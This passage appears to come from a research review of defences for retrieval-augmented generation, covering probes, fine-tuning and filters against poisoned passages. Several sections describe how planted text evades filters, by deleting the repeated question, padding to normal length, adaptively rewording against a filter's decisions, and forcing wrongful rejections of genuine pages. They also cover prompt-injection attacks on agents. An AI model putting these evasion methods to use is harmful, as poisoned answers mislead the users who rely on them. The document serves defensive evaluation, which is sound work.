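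### Few examples of each kind, but many kinds

The number of examples may matter less than their variety. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. The training sets contained 10 to 590 conversations written by language models, and each task covered four to six kinds of conversation. In the instruction task, two kinds of failure were contradicting a supplied source and drifting away from a retrieved document.

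Within any one kind, probes learned quickly. About 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind were typically enough for half of the possible improvement. The tasks differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others:

| Task | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
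| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training a probe on one kind of example is nearly enough to detect high-stakes situations in the other kinds. Detecting instruction following requires examples of each kind, and a probe trained on one real kind does little better than guessing on another. In every task, transfer also looked better on generated conversations than on real ones, as one would expect if generated examples resembled one another in ways that real ones don't.

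Checkervarty did not study conflicts between passages and memory, so it is unclear which pattern those conflicts follow. Still, the result explains how both sides could be partly right. Grft needed few examples when the test contained the same kinds of passage as the training set. This is little evidence of how it would handle a stale guideline, a conflict that takes several steps of reasoning to notice, or three passages that disagree. An operator could check whether a gate carries over by training it on one kind of bad passage and testing it on the others, which requires no new data if the examples are already labeled by kind.

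### Probes trained on ordinary tool use

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of AI agents and tested them on runs under attack, a more deliberate change in the data than a new dataset. The probes were meant to detect mistakes in using tools, such as calling the wrong function or giving it the wrong arguments. The study does not test whether a probe can judge retrieved passages, but it is relevant because it used the same sort of detector, a logistic regression on a frozen model's hidden state.

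The agents worked on 96 groups of tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. Bhandari and Lingthep compared the probe with three simple measures of uncertainty: the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call, their average log-probability, and how often four sampled outputs agreed. The table gives the AUROC of the probe and the entropy score for detecting wrong actions.

| Model | Ordinary use: probe | Entropy | Prompt injection: probe | Entropy | System override: probe | Entropy |
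|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Under the system override attack, the probe's score for the larger Qwen model fell below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate wrong actions as safer than right ones. All three uncertainty measures stayed above 0.7. These were the only differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other attacks, prompt injection and tool poisoning, had little effect on the probes.

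The probes also had a lower AUROC than entropy for all three models before any attack. Most of the table therefore shows probes that were weak from the start, and only the override result for the larger Qwen model looks like a collapse on new data. These results don't establish that a retrieval gate should use uncertainty scores, since low token probability did worse than guessing at detecting contradictory passages in Zeng and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

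### Training the whole model instead

If a small module generalizes poorly, one alternative is to fine-tune the model itself on far more examples. In *RbFT*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune two models of three billion parameters on 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, 100 times as many as Grft used. Each question came with five passages, some of which they had replaced with random passages, false passages or related passages that ranked low in the search. They made the false passages by having a Llama model invent a wrong answer and rewrite the originals to fit it.

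The model learned two tasks from this material: labeling each passage as helpful or as one of the three kinds of bad passage, and answering correctly despite the bad ones. After training, it answers in a single pass, so the method adds no model calls. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the three question sets. Without retrieval, the original model scored 26.5%.

| Passages | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | RbFT |
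|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 43.8% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| Each with a 40% chance of being false | 32.8% | 32.2% | 44.2% |
| All random | 7.1% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| All false | 9.0% | 19.6% | 33.8% |

These gains are large, and they were measured with several passages in the prompt, a setting in which Grft was not tested. Training the model to recognise bad passages was not enough to produce the gains. When every passage was false, a version trained on the labelling task and on answering from the original passages scored only 22.7%, while a version trained to answer from bad passages, without the labelling task, scored 30.3%.

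Oddly, the fine-tuned model in the table did better with five false passages than with five random ones, and better than the original model did with none. Tu and colleagues suggest that genuine context around a false answer may help the model recall the right one. The model may also have learned how the rewriting program disguises an answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same process made the training and test passages and the questions came from the same three datasets. It shows that fine-tuning works well on familiar defects but doesn't test whether it works on others.

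Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, did test for transfer. They trained models to resist misleading plans for solving a task, and gave them only bad plans in training. They then tested them with good plans too. A fine-tuning stage taught the model to produce a correct solution despite the bad plan, and a reinforcement-learning stage rewarded it for succeeding by any route. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored as follows:

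| Version | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

Fine-tuning on bad plans mostly taught the model to ignore plans. Bad plans hurt it much less, but good ones stopped helping. Reinforcement learning restored the benefit of good plans but removed half of the protection against bad ones. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so these differences amount to a few problems. A retrieval gate trained mainly on false passages could similarly learn to reject good text.

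Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models, without further training, on a different task: answering questions using a stored summary. The summary was either reliable or corrupted, and the models could check it against an archive. With a corrupted summary, accuracy was 10.0% before fine-tuning, 14.4% after it, and 13.3% after both stages. The trained models consulted the archive in 72–74% of these cases, up from 66%. Accuracy with a reliable summary stayed above 92%.

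The improvement extended to corrupted memory, but it was small and may not reflect better judgement of the summary. The fine-tuned model also improved with no summary at all, from 21.1% to 28.9%. A corrupted summary lowered its score by 14.5 points relative to no summary, compared with 11.1 points for the original model.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would use naturally occurring conflicts, because models may react differently to them than to constructed ones. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both kinds. When given two contradictory passages, every configuration with results was more than 30 points less accurate than when the passages agreed. When conflicts arose during the agents' research tasks, accuracy was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than in cases without conflict, but this comparison is loose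 because the two sets of cases involved different questions. A test of gates could avoid this problem by collecting documented changes, such as the *Loper Bright* ruling, and pairing each question with real pages from before and after the change. It would also need real errors, and questions on which the model's memory is wrong, so that a gate could not succeed by always trusting memory.

Each prompt should contain several passages, as a search would return, in varying order. The dataset from *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* partly meets this requirement. It has 5,781 items from ten sources, and 70% of them keep their original text. Items have an average of two to six pieces of evidence, depending on the type of conflict. Its tests also show that order matters. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised passages about different people or things with the same name, the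 first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary. But the dataset covers disagreements among passages, not between passages and the model's memory, and GPT-5 wrote the conflicting evidence for its scientific claims.

The test should also hold out whole subjects and kinds of conflict. A gate trained on swapped names in general trivia would then be tested on revised medical guidelines or software documentation, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Reporting the miss and false-positive rates for each kind of conflict would keep good results on easy cases, such as random passages, from hiding failures on hard ones.

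Finally, a test should compare the gate with a classifier that uses only surface features, such as the words of the question and passage, their overlap and their length. This extends Kazei's check on probes that predict what a model knows. Probes can pass such a check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time on the capability that the wording disguised, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. The surface classifier should be trained on the same examples as the gate, so that any advantage the gate has comes from the hidden states and not from extra data.

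## Do gates hold when someone writes text to pass them?

Testing a gate on new data can show whether it handles passages its designers did not foresee, but nobody wrote those passages to get past it. An attacker writes a passage for that purpose and can keep revising it until it gets through.

In the usual threat model, attackers can add passages to the collection, for example by publishing a web page or editing a wiki, but they can't change the model, the retriever or the gate. Studies differ in how much they assume attackers know. Kumar and Sahaym assume that attackers know the gate's method and thresholds, and that they can ask questions like any other user and learn whether their passage reached the model.

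This research starts with *PoisonedRAG* (2024), in which attackers planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. They had no access to the retriever's internals, yet succeeded on 97% of the targeted Natural Questions items. Rewording the question before the search did not stop the attack, nor did filtering by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Later filters often catch nearly all such passages in their designers' tests, and Kumar and Sahaym examined how much of that success comes from how the test passages were built.

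### A cue in the test passages

The released PoisonedRAG code puts the whole target question at the start of each planted passage so that it ranks highly in the search. Genuine pages rarely contain a user's question word for word, so a filter can catch the planted passages without judging what they claim. Kumar and Sahaym checked for this feature alone on Natural Questions and caught every planted passage, while rejecting 2.5% of the good ones.

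Length can also help identify planted passages. In their medical collection, the planted passages had about 40 words and were much shorter than nearly all the genuine ones, and word count alone separated the two perfectly.

They then surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used passages that contained the question. Five used passages with a different cue, such as unusual length or a fragment repeated up to ten times. Two used passages with neither, and the other six did not publish enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at their deployment threshold, although that count seems to include RobustRAG, which doesn't judge individual passages and so has no such rate.

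The survey also weakens the promising result that Ren and colleagues got from the model's attention. Their planted passages had 119 to 162 words and their clean ones exactly 100, so word count alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than their classifier's. The test therefore can't show whether their classifier relied on length.

To measure how much the repeated question matters, Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the passages released with PoisonedRAG. Of the shortened passages, 93% still ranked among the ten candidates for their question, compared with 99% before. The table shows how several filters performed at the thresholds intended for deployment.

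| Filter | Miss rate, with question | Miss rate, without | False positives, with question | False positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for the question only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

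RAGuard lost the most among the published filters. Cheng, Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). It retrieves three times as many passages as the model will read, splits each in half and computes the perplexity of both halves. It rejects a passage if the two perplexities differ by an unusual amount, if either is unusually high, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. It sets the thresholds for these tests using 1,000 passages sampled from the collection. A question at the start of a passage probably triggers the tests, because it matches the user's question and makes the perplexity of the first half differ from that of the second.

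Without the question, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because at a false-positive rate of 5% the filter would still miss about 80% of the planted passages.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender depend less on the question because they compare the retrieved passages with one another and look for groups of similar texts. This similarity is also a product of the attack, which creates five similar passages per question, and they remain similar when the question is deleted.

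When Kumar and Sahaym used the retriever from TrustRAG's released code and kept only the top five results, deleting the question from the planted passages reduced the average number retrieved per question from 4.79 to 2.40. A filter that forces attackers to delete the question therefore still makes the attack harder.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

RAGuard's ranking and decisions both got worse. In Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer, the ranking stayed mostly accurate but the decisions failed. The scorer is a small neural network that uses features such as length, word choice and overlap with the question, and it made no errors on the original medical passages. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the planted passages to normal length with randomly ordered words from genuine text. The AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the miss rate at the deployed threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%.

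Suppose such a gate sees 1,000 passages, 20 of them poisoned:

| Poisoned passages | Threshold | Poisoned, accepted | Poisoned, rejected | Good, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As deployed | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Padded | As deployed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | Reset to allow 5% false positives | 6 | 14 | 49 |

The numbers are rounded. The last two rows have the same passages, scores and AUROC. The scorer still rates most padded passages as more suspicious than most good ones, but nearly all the padded passages now score below the deployed threshold.

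The length feature caused the collapse. The scorer had learned that short passages are poisoned, so it treated normal length as a sign that a passage was safe. When Kumar and Sahaym removed that feature and retrained the scorer, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages. A model built from decision trees missed none, even with the length feature. The collapse is therefore specific to this network, and padding doesn't cause it in every detector.

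The operator can reset the threshold without examples of poison by scoring a sample of good passages and choosing the value that 5% of them exceed. But the last row still shows poor protection. If the 20 poisoned passages were five for each of four targeted questions, and the gate's misses were independent, each question would have about an 86% chance of keeping at least one planted passage. Some later attacks need only one.

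The zero in the last column is also uncertain. Each test had 400 candidate passages, about half of them planted, so the true false-positive rate could be up to about 1.5% even though none of the roughly 200 good passages was a false positive. At that rate, about 15 of the 980 good passages in the example would be false positives.

Padding with random words isolates the effect of length, but a real attacker would use fluent text. Padding with genuine medical sentences did more damage. The scorer's AUROC fell to 0.880, and it missed 57.0% of the planted passages even with the threshold reset. RAGuard missed 51.9% with this padding but none with the random words, because the model that computes its perplexity scores assigns random words low probability.

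When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the length cue, the scorer's AUROC fell to about 0.5, where no threshold can help. However, most of the attack failed because only 18% of those medical passages still ranked among the candidates.

These results also show a limit of setting the threshold by how bad each kind of error is. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, such a threshold led to the same decision on every passage as a threshold of 0.5 and one adjusted for the source's record, because the scores were so close to 0 or 1 that it did not matter where the threshold was. This kind of benchmark can't show whether an operator has chosen the threshold well.

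### An attacker who can query the gate

The attacks so far needed no information from the gate. Kumar and Sahaym also tested their own scorer against an attacker who reworded each passage up to 500 times and learned each time whether the new version passed. Of the reworded passages that the search still retrieved, 97.7% passed the scorer, and 85% of planted passages reached the model. They therefore do not recommend the scorer as a defence.

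They then gave the same passages to the other filters, without adapting the text to them.

| Filter | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 3.0% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| RAGuard | 16.2% | 89.7% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 36.8% | 4.0% | 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 48.7% |

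An attacker who tuned the text to one of these filters would probably do better against it. The "before" column is harder to interpret because the paper describes the starting passages as the ones without the question, but RAGuard missed only 16.2% of them, close to its earlier result with the question (19.1%) and far from its result without it (76.3%). If the passages did contain the question, part of the increase comes from removing it and not from the repeated rewording.

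Kumar and Sahaym list other limits. Each test used 40 questions and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 passages, while other researchers use millions. They wrote most of the planted text themselves from published templates and reimplemented most of the filters, so the original versions might behave differently. Their two cues predicted which collections would be easy for filters in general, but were wrong about the direction of change in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. They also did not test whether a filter can separate poison from a legitimate correction. Some published attacks present the false claim as the latest data or add timestamps, so the planted text looks like an update a gate should accept.

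### How the defenders tested their own filters

Cheng and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on RAGuard and found that it still caught most of the planted texts. In one, GPT-4 wrote the texts, and RAGuard missed 4.3–7.7% of them across five datasets. In the other, people rewrote the texts by hand, and it missed 0.8–2.3%. False-positive rates were between 2.6% and 10.0%.

These attacks were weak. The published instructions to GPT-4 are to write text that leads a model to the attacker's chosen answer. They do not mention RAGuard's tests, and nobody used the filter's decisions to improve the text. RAGuard also caught more of the hand-written passages than of the ordinary PoisonedRAG ones on all five datasets, so the rewriting made the passages easier to detect.

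Cheng and colleagues' choice of main attack may also have favoured RAGuard. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the retriever, which they consider the harder case. But attackers with that knowledge often tune individual words to raise a passage's rank, which produces the kind of unnatural text that a perplexity filter detects best. Kumar and Sahaym used fluent text, which may partly explain why RAGuard missed more of it even with the question included.

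Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, are more explicit about what their attacker knows. Their defence has three layers:

1. It converts the 50 retrieved passages into vectors with a second encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. It discards passages whose opening words closely match the question.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. It discards a passage that strongly contradicts its answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update.

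The first two layers together cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. The second layer alone cut it to 4% by detecting the repeated question.

The researchers then reworded the question at the start of each planted passage. On average, 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50 search results, but the second layer now caught almost none of them, and attack success rose to 32%. Adding the third layer reduced attack success to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

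This attacker knows only what kind of defence is in place. Bin Munir and colleagues define two stronger levels, in which the attacker also knows the second encoder or the exact thresholds, but they did not test either. They also withdrew their claim that TRIS resists adaptive attacks better than TrustRAG. In two adaptive tests, attacks succeeded 20% and 30% of the time against TrustRAG with its optional language-model check turned on, compared with 27% and 33% against TRIS. Each test had only 30 questions, so these differences amount to one or two answers.

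The third layer depends on the model's memory. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained and discarded none of the 50 genuine passages. That is the right behaviour when the model detects that it has no answer. The test did not cover facts that had changed since training.

*ShieldRAG* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which the attacker knew the retriever and the filter's thresholds. GPT-4o rewrote the five planted passages until all of them scored within the accepted range or it had made ten attempts. Rewriting raised the average number of planted passages that survived the first round of filtering from 1.07 to 2.27. The share of questions with planted text in the second round of evidence rose less, from 56% to 65%, perhaps because the extra passages mostly affected questions that already had some.

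### The cost of rejecting text that repeats the question

The repeated question is such a strong cue that an operator might reject any passage containing it. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how such a rule affects ordinary searches. They used 623 queries from SciFact and NFCorpus, two collections of scientific and medical text, and added five planted documents per query.

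Without a filter, the attack took little skill. When the planted documents contained the full query, a modern retriever that compares vectors ranked at least one of them in the top ten for every query. Knowing part of the query was often enough. On 162 longer SciFact queries, a search combining two older retrieval methods ranked planted documents in the top ten 39.5% of the time when they contained two randomly chosen query words, and 89.5% of the time when they contained four.

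The filter rejects documents that contain more than a given share of the query's words, with rare words counting for more. The table shows how often planted documents with four query words still reached the top ten, and the ranking quality without an attack. Ranking quality is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents are nearer the top.

| Filter | SciFact: attack reaches top ten | SciFact: quality, no attack | NFCorpus: attack reaches top ten | NFCorpus: quality, no attack |
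|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | not listed | 0.465 | not listed | 0.267 |
| Reject at 95% overlap | 78.0% | 0.440 | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| Reject at 40% overlap | 5.3% | 0.082 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

At 95%, the rule stopped every document containing the full query in both collections. It reduced ranking quality only slightly on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus. NFCorpus queries average only about two and a half usable words, so a genuine document on the subject can easily contain all of them. The stricter rule stopped most of the four-word attacks but made search nearly useless on both collections. Sung and colleagues found no threshold that worked well on both.

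They measured only what the search returned, not whether a model would then give the attacker's answer. A planted text can also fail before it reaches any gate. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested prompt injections in a complete system, where changing a document also changes its place in the search results. About a fifth of the attacks failed at the search stage, and the rest tended to rank lower, so tests that put the planted text straight into the prompt overstate the attacker's success.

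### Making a gate reject good text

An attacker can sometimes succeed by making the gate reject true text, without getting it to accept anything false. For example, an older model will keep describing *Chevron* as current law if the attacker makes the gate reject the passages that report the *Loper Bright* ruling.

When a filter compares passages with one another, planted text can make it reject good ones. Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG rejected 20.5% of good passages on Natural Questions when there was no attack and 55.2% under PoisonedRAG. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 56.2%, even though the filter caught 94.1% of the planted passages. They define "detection accuracy" as the share of all passages classified correctly, but their published values almost always equal one minus the miss rate, which leaves out the rejected good passages.

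Kumar and Sahaym found a much lower false-positive rate, about 12%, when they ran TrustRAG's released code. Some of the difference may be because they ran only its first stage, while Cheng and colleagues describe a further step that assesses the texts. In another test, TrustRAG left the model with no passages at all on 84 of 100 questions. This was mostly correct, since all five retrieved passages were planted on 86 of the 100, but the attacker had still pushed the genuine pages out of the results.

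The attack tuned to Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer had a similar side effect. TrustRAG missed few of the attack's passages, but its false-positive rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7%. RAGDefender rejected 5.5% of good medical passages under the original attack and 59.9% when the attacker padded the planted text with genuine sentences. Kumar and Sahaym also rebuilt ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter and gave it ten candidates, about half of them planted. It rejected 45.8% of the good passages and accepted 93.5% of the planted ones. The filter is designed for cases where most passages are genuine, which was not true in this test.

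In all these experiments, the attacker was trying to get false text accepted, and the wrongful rejections were a by-product. An attacker who set out to cause wrongful rejections might do more damage. Dahal and Xiong also found that a defence can introduce the attacker's answer on some questions while preventing it on others, so the number of questions that get the attacker's answer does not always fall.

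Gates that track each source's record face a related problem. Kumar and Sahaym simulated one that counts bad reviews of a source for four times as long as good ones. A source with a long clean record could have 19 passages confirmed as poisoned before its rating fell to that of an unknown source. Counting bad reviews for longer also hurts honest sources. If reviewers wrongly marked more than 11.5% of an honest source's passages as poisoned, its rating would fall below that of an unknown source. If good and bad reviews counted for equally long, that limit would be 34.3%.

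### Gates that read hidden states

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on a gate that reads hidden states, such as Grft. Kumar and Sahaym's ten defences examine the text of the passages or their vector representations, so the results do not apply directly to such gates. Bhandari and Lingthep tested probes on attacks that targeted the agent but were not designed to evade the probes.

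The closest published detector is *RevPRAG* (2024), which uses a model's internal activations to identify answers that come from poisoned text. It reports both kinds of error, but Kumar and Sahaym could not determine whether its planted passages contained the target question and found no test with the question removed. Its good results could therefore depend on the same cue as RAGuard's.

Choudhary and colleagues partly succeeded in attacking their own attention filter, which gives some reason to expect that hidden-state gates are vulnerable too. Attention and hidden states both depend on the passage's wording, so an attacker with a copy of the model can observe how each rewording changes them. It is an open question whether the attacker could keep a hidden-state gate closed and still make the model give the wrong answer. If a text kept Grft's gate closed, the unmodified model would process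 it, and that model usually follows a contradictory passage.

### Planted pages in public assistants

Planted text can mislead widely used assistants, as a BBC reporter showed in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (2026). He describes publishing an article with invented claims, including that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claims, while Anthropic's Claude did not. The assistants sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, but they seemed to treat it more seriously for a while after he added the sentence "this is not satire". Chatbots also repeated his invented ranking of hula-hooping traffic police officers.

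These claims were easy to plant because no other page was likely to discuss them. A gate that checks for agreement had nothing to compare them with, and the models had no memory of the subject that could conflict with the page.

Fake shops are a more harmful example. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the company Podqi asked assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as those impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands. The sites' owners may have built them to deceive shoppers and search engines, without any AI system in mind.

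Assistants did better on well-known falsehoods. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sources, to write questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Such stories often attract published corrections, which an assistant can weigh against the false pages.

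The companies do not publish enough about their systems to show which gates, if any, were active in these cases. A failure could have come from the search, a filter or the model itself.
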